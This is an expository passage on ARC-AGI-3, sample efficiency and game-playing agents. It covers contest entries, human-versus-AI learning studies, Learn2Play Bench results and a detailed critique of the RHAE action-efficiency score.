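The results of the current ARC-AGI-3 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, point the same way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* page offers $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100% and forbids internet access during evaluation, so entrants can't call the large commercial models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* reports the three best open-source entries up to 30 June 2026, and all three choose their actions with a language model that runs locally:

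- Tufa Labs won with The Duck, in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model plays by writing and running Python code.
- Reki came second with an agent that shows pictures of the board to a Gemma model and asks for the next one to four actions.
- Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad came third with forge, a similar agent that can also generate several candidate actions and choose between them. Its best run had the extra machinery switched off.

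Search programs took the first four places in the preview, so this looks like a complete reversal. Some of it must come from the change in what the contest rewards, since ranking by efficiency would have put a language-model agent second even in 2025. The milestone prize also covers only teams that published their code, so someone may have a strong unreleased search program.

Some newer agents still use a record of what they have tried. Reki's program detects when clicking on a type of object never changes anything and stops clicking on that type for the rest of the level. The *ARC-AGI-3 Wayfinder Agent*, another Kaggle entry, combines a graph of hashed states with a network that predicts frame changes. According to Smit, Tufa Labs' newer agent writes simplified models of a game in Python and searches those with standard algorithms. Searching the models saves environment actions, but only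 if they match the game.

Learning during play reduces the number of actions an agent can take in a contest with a time limit. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes an entry in which a world model, trained beforehand on the 25 public games, ranks the actions that an exploration program might take. The model updates itself after every valid action, which brings the time per action to 0.74 seconds. With 110 hidden games to play in 8.6 hours, the agent gets about 380 actions in a game controlled by keys, compared with up to 96,000 in the preview. It scored 0.20 on the public leaderboard, which uses half of the hidden games. This score can't be compared directly with the preview percentages because both the games and the scoring have changed.

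ARC Prize closes entries on 2 November 2026 and announces results on 4 December, so there is no final ranking yet.

Language-model agents can also miss a move that a search with a record of its attempts would try. Jeroen Cottaar, another member of the Tufa Labs team, says in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview that their agents often work out that they must bring the right object to the exit of a maze, but then stop one move short. The last step appears to lead outside the maze, so the model decides it is impossible and never tries it. Cottaar says a person would just try it. The graph explorer would also try the step if it reached that square, because the step was untested.

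## What makes learning sample-efficient

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The graph explorer did badly by this measure when it took 69,000 actions to finish a level of vc33 that requires about 50. An agent can avoid most of that trial and error if it starts with relevant knowledge, chooses actions that reveal a lot about the rules, and applies what it learns to new situations.

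### Measuring how fast an agent learns

An evaluator can set a target and count the experience each agent needs to reach it, or set a budget and see how far each agent gets. These methods can rank the same agents differently. Suppose one agent clears three of a game's six levels in its first 500 actions and then gets stuck, while another clears nothing in 500 actions but finishes the game within 5,000. The first agent ranks higher with a budget of 500 actions, but the second ranks higher if the target is to clear all six levels. A claim about sample efficiency therefore needs a target or a budget, and a unit of experience. Researchers have counted experience in hours of play, screen frames, attempts and actions. Action efficiency is sample efficiency measured in environment actions.

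Regret is the reward an agent loses by not making the best choices from the start. The standard example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines whose payout rates the player doesn't know. If the best machine pays an average of μ* per pull, and the player collects an average total of G over T pulls, the player's regret is:

T × μ* − G

Suppose one machine pays $1 on 60% of pulls and the other pays $1 on 40%. Over 1,000 pulls, always playing the better machine earns $600 on average, while picking at random earns $500, a regret of $100. A player who tries each machine once and then stays with the one that did better, breaking ties with a coin toss, chooses the worse machine 40% of the time and has an average regret of about $80. A player who tries each machine 50 times first loses an average of $10 during the trials but then chooses the worse machine only about 2% of the time, so the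 average regret is about $14.

In a game where every action counts equally and the player only has to finish, regret is the number of actions above the minimum. A player who takes 40 actions on a level that needs 12 has a regret of 28. Even an ideal learner would have some regret the first time it plays, because it must use some actions to find out the rules. ARC Prize observed that people found the shortest routes through its preview games only after many practice runs, which is a good reason for RHAE to compare agents with first-time players rather than with the shortest possible route.

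### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed in 2019 defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program developed this way can play superb chess and be unable to learn anything else.

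His definition therefore controls for what the system already knew and how much practice it had. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill, it is an average over many tasks of:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations in the test differ from those the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had before learning the task, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Chollet defines these quantities using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. No general method can compute that length, so a benchmark has to approximate these quantities. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to limit the useful priors to core knowledge, and it measures experience by the number of actions taken.

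Controlling for priors is difficult with a language model. Its training text may include game manuals, walkthroughs and the source code of thousands of puzzles, and its action count includes none of this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could add to these priors by training a model on tasks like those in a benchmark. The developer would ask a model to invent and solve such tasks, keep the solutions that a verifier (a reliable check of success) accepts, and train on the reasoning behind them, repeating this for millions of tasks. The resulting model might need very few actions on a new task of the same kind because it did most of its learning during training.

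This matters for predicting how the agent will do on a task its training did not cover, which is usually why people care about learning ability. It doesn't matter much to someone who only wants the task done. Besides hiding the test games, evaluators can choose rules that make prior knowledge useless or misleading.

### What prior knowledge saves

Suppose that one of the 4,096 cells in an ARC-AGI-3 frame is a live button and the rest do nothing. A player who clicks the cells without repeating any is equally likely to find the button on any click from the first to the last, so the average is (4,096 + 1)/2, or about 2,048 clicks. If the player correctly assumes that the button is one of 12 visible objects, the average falls to (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5 clicks, a reduction by a factor of about 315.

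If the assumption is wrong and none of the 12 objects responds, the player has wasted only 12 clicks and can go back to trying the cells. But a player who never gives up the assumption will never find the button, like the Tufa Labs agents that stopped one move short of the exit.

People depend heavily on such assumptions. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) describes versions of a game altered so that particular kinds of prior knowledge no longer helped. When players couldn't use some of that knowledge, their average time to finish rose from about two minutes to more than 20. The most important priors were general ones, such as the expectations that a scene contains objects and that similar-looking things behave alike.

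### Informative experiments

Suppose a door opens only for a player who carries the right item, which is equally likely to be any of 16, and the player can carry several items at once. The player can take eight items to the door. If it opens, the right item is among those eight, and if not, it is among the other eight. Testing half of the remaining candidates each time identifies the right item in four tests.

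A player who tests 16 items one at a time needs between 1 and 15 tests, because 15 failures identify the last item. The average is 135/16, or about 8.4. The advantage of halving grows quickly with the number of items. With 1,024 items, halving takes ten tests, while testing one at a time takes about 512 on average.

Testing half of the items at once is better than testing one at a time because the result is harder to predict. A yes-or-no test gives the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. Testing one item out of 16 gives about 0.34 bits on average, since the answer is no 15 times out of 16. More generally, an agent can choose the action with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most.

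A real game may not offer such convenient tests. If the player can carry only one item, they can't test half the items at once, and the best strategy is to start with the likeliest one. A test may also take many moves to set up. One that gives one bit but needs 30 moves to arrange is worse than three quick tests that give half a bit each.

### Reusing a rule

An agent that understands why an action worked can use that knowledge again. Suppose a game has six levels, each showing the same 12 kinds of object, and one kind is always the live button. An agent that starts from scratch on each level needs an average of 6.5 clicks per level, or 39 in total. An agent that remembers which kind is the button needs an average of 6.5 clicks on the first level and one on each of the other five, or 11.5 in total.

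The graph explorer gets no such benefit, since every new level consists of new states. An agent that does generalise can fail if the rule changes. If the live button becomes a different kind of object on the fourth level, an agent that is too sure of its rule will keep clicking on the old kind.

### People and machines in Atari-style games

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, compared 127 people with Double DQN (DDQN), an improved version of the DQN program that Machado and colleagues tested. They recruited the players online and assigned each to one of four games, which the player had not tried before. People could outscore a fully trained DDQN in Frostbite and Venture, while DDQN could outscore people in Amidar and Stargunner. The researchers told the players which keys they could use, left them to work out the rest, and had them play for at least 15 minutes.

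In all four games, people took a few minutes to pass the scores that DDQN reached after 46 hours and 115 hours of play. Within their 15 minutes of play, they also matched a professional game tester who had practiced for two hours, in every game except Amidar. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that comparing playing times is unfair to DDQN, which has to learn to see as well as to play.

They then used Frostbite to find out why people learned so quickly. One group played a version with the animals blurred, so that a bird or a fish looked like a generic object. Another group read the game's original manual first, and a third watched someone else play in a video shorter than 90 seconds.

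| Condition | Players | Average score in first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 |
| Watched a player | 72 | 1,144 |

Blurring the images in Frostbite made no significant difference. Knowing about real birds is not much help in a game where birds push the player around. The result fits with the finding that general priors about objects matter most. However, water, ice floes and igloos were still recognisable in the blurred version. Reading the manual helped a great deal, even though it contained no moves to copy. Tsividis and colleagues take this as a hint that people use such information to build a model of the game and then plan with it.

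Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, made the comparison in actions instead of hours. They used 90 simple games in the style of Atari, with four to six levels each. Three hundred people played six games each, so every game had 20 players. All objects appeared as plain coloured blocks, and the colours varied from player to player, so nobody could guess an object's role from its appearance. As in the earlier study, the players learned which keys to use and nothing else. The new study scored each player's learning efficiency as:

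(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ actions taken)

A player who clears all five levels in 1,000 actions scores 1 × 0.005 = 0.005. One who clears two of the five in 1,000 actions scores 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008, less than a sixth as much. The number of completed levels appears in both factors, so a player can't make up for giving up early by playing quickly.

People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games, more than 1,000 times on 45 and more than 10,000 times on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, DDQN cleared the first level as quickly as people did. But it took 250,000 actions to clear the first two levels and had not cleared the third after a million. It also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while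 people touched them only a handful of times.

Tsividis and colleagues also built a program called EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent). EMPA represents a game as a short description of its objects, what happens when two kinds of object touch, and how a player wins or loses. It looks for the description that best explains what it has seen and uses it to simulate the results of possible moves. With only ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions, but tests that each ruled out half of the remaining descriptions would single one out in only about 125 steps. EMPA explores by planning routes to the most informative event, which in these games is always contact between two kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than theirs on about two-thirds.

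This doesn't show that EMPA learns as well as a person does in general, because it receives a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it searches for rules in a subset of the language the games are written in. In Chollet's terms, EMPA has very strong priors for these games and DDQN has almost none, so the huge gap between them is little evidence of how well either uses its experience. Tsividis and colleagues don't present DDQN as a fair competitor, and they leave open whether EMPA's approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less well.

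Their comparison of EMPA with a weakened version of itself is better evidence for the value of informative experiments. The weakened version kept EMPA's other knowledge but took occasional random actions instead of planning its exploration. It failed badly in games where the player has to do several things in the right order, such as picking up a key and then opening a door, before finding out how to win.

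ARC Prize credits the 2021 study as the inspiration for its own scoring by action count.

### Exploring from the prompt

DDQN learns by adjusting its neural network's weights over many thousands of actions. A language-model agent usually learns in context, from the record of its earlier actions in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. How efficiently it learns depends partly on whether it explores.

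*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether general-purpose language models can explore without being specially trained to do so. Earlier work had shown that a neural network of the same general type can explore in context if its developers train it on records of other agents learning or of experts at work. In the new tests, the models played multi-armed bandits. The prompt described the machines and listed the results so far, and the model chose the next machine to try. Bandits are a good place to start because, with no map to remember and no hidden goal, they isolate the choice between trying something new and sticking with what has worked.

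What makes learning sample-efficient seems to depend on the task. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) cites work that uses bandit benchmarks to distinguish cases where prompting is enough from cases where the agent needs an explicit bandit algorithm. Good results on bandits would not show how a model explores a game with many rules, where it also has to decide what to test.

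### Learn2Play Bench

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests current models on 20 new text games. The agent receives a goal and a list of valid actions but has to discover the rules by playing. Some of the rules contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't, so an agent that relies on what it knows about offices will do badly until it pays attention to the results of its actions. The games are deterministic and need no visual skill, which removes one possible reason for failure on ARC-AGI-3.

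The benchmark measures experience in attempts. An agent plays each game five times in a row, or ten times for the five hardest games, and may use what it learned in earlier attempts. It plays three such series per game, starting each with no memory of the previous ones. Ten of the games are identical in every attempt, while the other ten change visible details, such as the characters or the menu, but keep the same rules.

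Li and colleagues convert every score to a percentage of a reference score, which for 14 of the games is exact and for the rest is an estimate or only partly proven. The five hardest games count for half of the total. They report four measures:

- Max is the agent's best score in a series, averaged over the three series.
- Mean is its average score over all attempts.
- Learning Gain is its average score in the last few attempts minus its average in the first few. "A few" means two attempts in a series of five and three in a series of ten.
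- Learning Slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per attempt.

If an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70, its Max is 70 and its Mean is 46. Its Learning Gain is 65 − 25 = 40, and its Learning Slope is 13. An agent that scores 70 every time has the same Max but a gain and slope of zero. This agent may be recalling a familiar strategy, or it may have worked out the rules during its first attempt. Gain and slope can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they only measure improvement between attempts.

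The table shows results for 11 models that used OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. It also shows results for two models that used their developers' own harnesses, and for the human players.

| Model or group | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
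| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
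| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
| Best human record for each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Average of all human players | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Among the models in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest scores and Qwen 3.8 Max improves the most, but Qwen's lead is small. Its Learning Gain is 1.4 points above GPT-6 Astra's and 2.2 above Opus 5.5's, while each model's gain has a standard deviation of about four points between series. The harness makes a much larger difference. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to Codex raised its Max score by 17 points, and Opus 5 in Claude Code did better on every measure than any model in OpenCode.

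The game logs contain both good and bad experiments. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and must infer his tastes from what he accepts. In one series, Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, concluded that sourness didn't matter, then ruled out temperature and tested saltiness. In three of its five attempts, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others.

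Even a strong model can stop exploring too early. In GemForge, a game where players combine ingredients to make valuable gems, an Opus 5 agent concluded after one failed combination that it should "never combine tier-3 gems". It treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan that scored 426 out of a possible 791.

Changing a game's details between attempts shows whether an agent has learned a rule or just remembers what worked. Li and colleagues measured how quickly each agent's score rose with and without such changes. When nothing changed, Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt and Opus 5 by 4.10. When the details changed, Sonnet 5 improved by only 2.23 points per attempt, while Opus 5 improved by 3.51. In SynergyCorp, a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 had learned that the things on a boss's desk indicate which actions the boss prefers. In one attempt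 limited to 30 actions, it could often choose well immediately and scored 137. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee a good score. In Haunted Inn, an Opus 5 agent correctly listed which guests could not have which rooms, but it then gave each guest the first safe room available and had no safe room left for the last guest.

### The human record

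Li and colleagues report that the top human players beat every agent, with a Max of 84.3 against 80.1 for Opus 5.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the human figure averages the best record from each of the 20 games, so it is not one person's score. The agents' scores were not selected this way. If an agent's best scores in its three series of a game were 40, 60 and 80, its Max for that game would be 60, not 80.

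Choosing the best of many players raises the score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose 25 players differ only by luck, and their best scores have an average of 43.6, the actual average for all the students, and a standard deviation of 21 points. The luckiest player would score about 85 on average. The students no doubt also differed in skill, but the published averages don't separate skill from luck. Ten of the 11 models in OpenCode scored higher than the average for all students.

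The comparison shows that, in a typical game, at least one student found a better strategy than the agents usually did, but not that people learn these games more efficiently than the best agents. The conditions also differed, since the students could not use code and the agents could write programs to analyse their results. Those programs helped the agents in Model Auditor, a game about predicting the behaviour of an unknown machine. The two students with the best records in that game had almost stopped testing the machine by their fourth attempt.

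Li and colleagues suggest that people score higher because they explore more. In games that stay the same, the researchers measured how similar a player's or agent's actions were in consecutive attempts, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.54 for the top three students in each game and 0.66 for agents using Opus 5. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

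This evidence is suggestive at best. The 33% is 13 of 39 cases, and Li and colleagues selected those students for their high scores, which makes new personal bests more likely. One agent in the comparison kept no memory between attempts, so it could not detect that it was repeating itself.

### Raw histories and summarised lessons

An agent that plays repeatedly needs a way to carry experience from one attempt to the next. The simplest method Li and colleagues tested, called Memory, copies the full record of earlier attempts into the prompt. Other methods replace the record with something shorter. For example, Reflexion writes down lessons after each attempt, and EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small program that helps it read the game.

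Keeping the full record is a strong, simple method, but it isn't reliably the best. Full records gave the best results with Kimi K3, where their Max was 63.3 against 62.4 for EvoTest and their Learning Gain was 16.9 against 14.8 for Reflexion. With Opus 5, they led on none of the four measures, and their Max was 60.9 against 66.1 for EvoTest. Averaged over these two models and GPT-5 Mini, full records had the best Mean, Learning Gain and slope, while Reflexion had the best Max.

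An agent that keeps the full record can do better because a summary may turn weak evidence into a firm rule. In one GemForge series, an agent using EvoTest combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. EvoTest later gave the agent a rule never to combine any second- or third-tier gems, including pairs it had never tried. The agent then avoided the experiments that would have shown the rule was wrong. Its scores across the series were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. With the full record, it could have seen that the rule was based on a single failure. Li and colleagues note that this one case does not prove that summarising caused the overall difference between the methods.

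A summary can be as useful as the full record. In a bandit with fixed payout rates, the number of pulls and the total winnings for each machine contain everything in the record that helps the player choose, so a short table is as informative as a list of 1,000 pulls and much easier to read. But in a game with unknown rules, the agent doesn't know in advance which details will matter, so any summary may leave out an important one.

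Full records are also expensive. With Opus 5, Memory cost an estimated $3.09 per attempt, compared with $1.17 for EvoTest, because the harness sent the whole history to the model again before every action. Once the history is too long for the prompt, the oldest attempts drop out. As a compromise, Li and colleagues suggest that the agent store short rules and link each one to the attempts that support it, so it can check the evidence when a rule stops working.

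## Scoring agents by actions relative to human players

ARC-AGI-3 scores agents by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), which compares each agent with first-time human players. RHAE measures experience in actions rather than attempts, the unit Learn2Play Bench uses.

### How the score works

Suppose the human baseline for a level is h actions and an agent finishes the level in a actions. The agent's score for the level is:

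(h ÷ a)²

An agent scores 100% on a level if it matches the baseline, 25% if it takes twice as many actions, 1% if it takes ten times as many, and zero if it doesn't finish.

An agent that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score above 100% on a level, up to a cap of 115%. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level with a baseline of 20 actions, where an agent discovers an exploit that takes two. Without the cap, the agent would score 10,000% for that level, and its results on the other levels would hardly affect its score for the game.

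The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, and each level's weight is its number. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. The first level gets the least weight because it is an easy tutorial that an agent might finish by luck. If a game has n levels with scores S₁ to Sₙ, and the agent completes the first k of them, the game score is the smaller of these two numbers:

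(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

(1 + 2 + … + k) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

The second number is a completion cap, which prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones unusually well. An agent that scores 115% on each of the first three of five levels has a weighted average of 46%, but the cap lowers its game score to 40%. The agent's RHAE is the average of its game scores.

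The Foundation compares actions level by level because levels differ so much in length. In vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50. If the Foundation added up the actions for the whole game, wasting five actions on the sixth level would count as much as doubling the number of actions on the first.

RHAE is modelled on Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), a robot navigation score that Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018. A robot scores zero if it doesn't reach its destination. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took, so a robot that travels 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 scores 50%. The Foundation replaced the shortest route with a human action count, squared the ratio and added the level weights.

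The Foundation considers the effect of the cut-off on scores negligible, because an agent that finished a level just as it reached the cut-off of five times the human median would score only 4% for it. This is true for that level, but an agent stopped there also loses every later level. Suppose the second level of a five-level game has a baseline of 20 actions, and an agent needs 110 to finish it because it has to work out a new rule, but matches the baseline on every other level. It would score 87% without the cut-off and 7% with it. The Foundation's view is reasonable only if agents that are very slow on one level usually do badly on the later ones too.

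### Where the 115% cap applies

The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps h ÷ a at 1.15 before squaring it, so an agent could score up to 1.15², or 132%, for a level. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, which would mean that the cap comes after the squaring. Other researchers have used both versions. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) caps the ratio first, while *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) squares it first.

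The current documentation supports squaring the ratio before applying the cap. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the level score as the squared ratio, then states that an agent faster than people "can receive at most 1.15". ARC Prize's (2026) release notes for the game software also describe an increase in the "per-level score cap from 100% to 115%". The ambiguity probably arose when ARC Prize made this change in April 2026, because the order made no difference under the old cap of 100% (1² is 1).

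Applying the new cap before squaring rather than after can raise a score a lot. Suppose an agent takes half the baseline number of actions on each of the first four levels of a five-level game and twice the baseline on the fifth. It scores 85% if the cap is applied after squaring and 96.5% if it is applied before.

### A worked example

Consider a game with five levels and human baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. Agent A takes 10, 25, 30, 50 and 60 actions, so its level scores are 100%, 64%, 100%, 64% and 69.4%. Its game score is:

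(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.694) ÷ 15 = 75.4%

The table compares it with three other agents. The third column shows what each would score if the Foundation kept the level weights but didn't square the ratios.

| Agent | Levels completed | Score without squaring | RHAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close to the baseline on every level | 100% | 86.4% | 75.4% |
| B: four times the baseline on every level | 100% | 25% | 6.25% |
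| C: matches the baseline on three levels, then stops | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| D: matches the baseline on one level, then stops | 20% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

A test that recorded only completion would give A and B the same score, although B needed more than three times as many actions. RHAE clearly separates them, and it also ranks C far above B, even though B finished the game and C did not. This ranking makes sense for measuring how quickly an agent learns, but someone who only needed the game finished would prefer B to C.

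B and D have almost the same RHAE, even though B can finish the whole game slowly and D can't get past the tutorial. A low RHAE is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how many levels the agent completed.

### The human players

The Foundation recruited members of the public and tested them in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. It recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Staff prompted them to finish a game after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The Foundation excluded the sessions of a few people who raced through the games with little effort.

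The Foundation planned for ten people to try each game, and it considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. When it says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that most people solve most games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants and lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players completed the game in 145 of these plays (42%). All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

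To set the baseline for a level, the Foundation ranks everyone who completed it by number of actions, from fewest to most, and takes the median. If the number of people is even, it takes the higher of the two middle counts, which it calls the "upper median". When either four or five people complete the level, the baseline is the third-place player's action count.

### The revision of April 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, it scored agents against the second-best human player on each level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the Foundation skipped the best player to avoid measuring agents against an outlier. On 14 April, the Foundation changed the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

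ARC Prize changed the baseline to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, a player had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice made the shortest solution impossible. When the baseline was the second-best player's action count, one unlucky guess could dominate the score for the level. ARC Prize also raised the cap so that strong results on other levels could offset a bad one. Under the old cap, a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%.

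The choice of baseline can change an agent's score considerably. If five people finish a level in 20, 30, 45, 60 and 90 actions, an agent that takes 60 scores 25% against the second-best player and 56% against the median. In practice, however, ARC Prize put the net effect of both changes at about half a percentage point, for people as well as machines. The baseline stays the same when only two or three people complete a level, because the upper median is then the second-best player. Judging by the published plays, this applies to the last and most heavily weighted level in five of the 25 public games.

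Half a percentage point was large relative to the scores of models at the time. The Decoder's launch report lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In the revised *ARC-AGI-3* paper, Opus leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%, but with scores this low, the order of the models meant very little. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which more generous scoring can't explain, so the Foundation must have changed something else as well.

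The higher cap also lets an agent score 100% without matching the median human on every level. In the worked example's game, an agent that does very well on the first four levels can take 59 actions on the fifth, where the baseline is 50, and still score 100%. ARC Prize writes that an AI scoring 100% has matched or beaten the median human on every level, but this was true only under the old cap.

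### The case for counting actions

The Foundation's argument starts from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A player learns an unfamiliar game by acting and seeing what happens, so the number of actions indicates how much experience the player needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* describes this count as a measure of how efficiently a player turns information from the environment into a working strategy. First-time human players provide the baseline, so an agent that needs no more actions than they do learns the game as efficiently as a person.

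The *ARC-AGI-3* paper adds that counting actions penalises blind trial and error, and that an agent that acts less is exposed to fewer hazards.

The argument is strongest against brute-force search. An agent that needs 100 times as many actions as a person scores 0.01% for the level, even if it was certain to succeed eventually. A high score is weaker evidence that an agent learns as efficiently as a person, because luck, the choice of human players, prior knowledge and computation all affect the score.

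### Luck and the squared ratio

A few unnecessary actions lower the score much more on a short level than on a long one. An agent that makes two extra clicks scores 44% if the baseline is 4 actions, but 92% if the baseline is 50. The level weights mostly correct for this, since the shortest levels tend to come first and early levels count least. In a game with seven levels, dropping from 100% to 44% on the first level lowers the game score by only two percentage points, and the Foundation then averages over 55 games. Conclusions drawn from a single level are more vulnerable to luck.

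The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person should get much less than half the credit. momom2, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, objects that there is no good reason for such a steep penalty, and that it makes RHAE close to a yes-or-no test of whether an agent matches people. The first objection is fair, because the Foundation explains why it wanted a steeper penalty than a plain ratio, but not why it chose a square over, say, a power of 1.5. The second now looks exaggerated, since models have earned many intermediate scores. Zeng and colleagues list 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

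Squaring also favours erratic agents. If the baseline is 40 actions, an agent that always takes 80 scores 25%. An agent that takes 40 half the time and 120 the other half also averages 80 actions but scores 56%. Without squaring, the scores would be 50% and 67%. An agent that acts on its first guess may therefore outscore a more careful one that uses the same number of actions overall.

Liew proposes a theoretical reason for squaring the ratio in RHAE. He argues that an agent must trade speed against the information it gains from each action, and that the squared ratio can be read as a penalty for handling this trade-off badly. His agent explores for up to 40% of the human baseline on the first level before committing to a plan, with a minimum of 5 actions and a maximum of 30.

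The 40% figure doesn't follow from the formula, and Liew calls it an "empirical heuristic". It comes from tests on five games. Exploring for one action or for five solved two games each, while exploring for three solved one. The theory also depends on an assumption about the shape of the trade-off that he proves only for a special class of environments. The formula has no term for information gained. Under it, exploration is worthwhile whenever it saves more actions than it uses, and the right amount depends on the game.

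Liew's results are also doubtful. He counts ten public games as solvable with one blind action, although every game has at least six levels and each level takes at least one action. He also reports that random play won none of the 25 games in 200 actions each, which is hard to explain if a single action can win ten of them. He scores each solved game at 132%, but the official rules allow at most 100%. He found that an error in the game software could register as a win, and the software logged an error just before his agent's wins in ft09.

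### Which people the baseline represents

The baseline for a level comes only from the players who completed it. On the last level of bp35, 2 of 14 players did. The baseline therefore represents a typical successful player, who is probably better at the game than a typical player.

Since the Foundation defines the human score as 100%, it doesn't report what an average person would score. momom2 estimated 40% to 80% from the published graphs, with help from Claude. Human data released later can be used to check the top of this range. For the five public games with exactly ten plays each, ARC Prize lists how many levels every player completed. The number of levels completed caps a player's score, and the caps for those 50 plays average 67%, so the average score could not have been higher than that, however few actions the players took. Most would have scored less, since many used more actions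 than the baseline. Five games are a small sample, but they suggest that 100% is well above the average human score.

People also had little incentive to save actions. They earned $5 for solving a game regardless of how many actions they took, and a time limit encouraged them to try things quickly. Some did restart a level to find a more efficient solution, but others might have used fewer actions if the Foundation had paid them to. Selecting successful players makes the baseline harder for an agent to match, while the lack of incentive makes it easier, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

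### Experience before the test

ARC Prize says it gave people and machines identical information, including the prompt and list of controls, and told neither that this was an ARC test. Conditions during the game were therefore similar, but RHAE does not account for prior knowledge, including what a model has read and what adults have learned from decades of handling objects and, often, playing video games.

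Human players and models also differ in their experience of the format. Participants attempted about nine games per session, so by the last one they had practised on about eight others. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model's notes last for only one game, but a model can learn about the format in training. The public games came out in March 2026, and the training data of the two highest-scoring models in Zeng and colleagues' list, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, extends to April and May. That data may include discussions of the public games, or even solutions to them.

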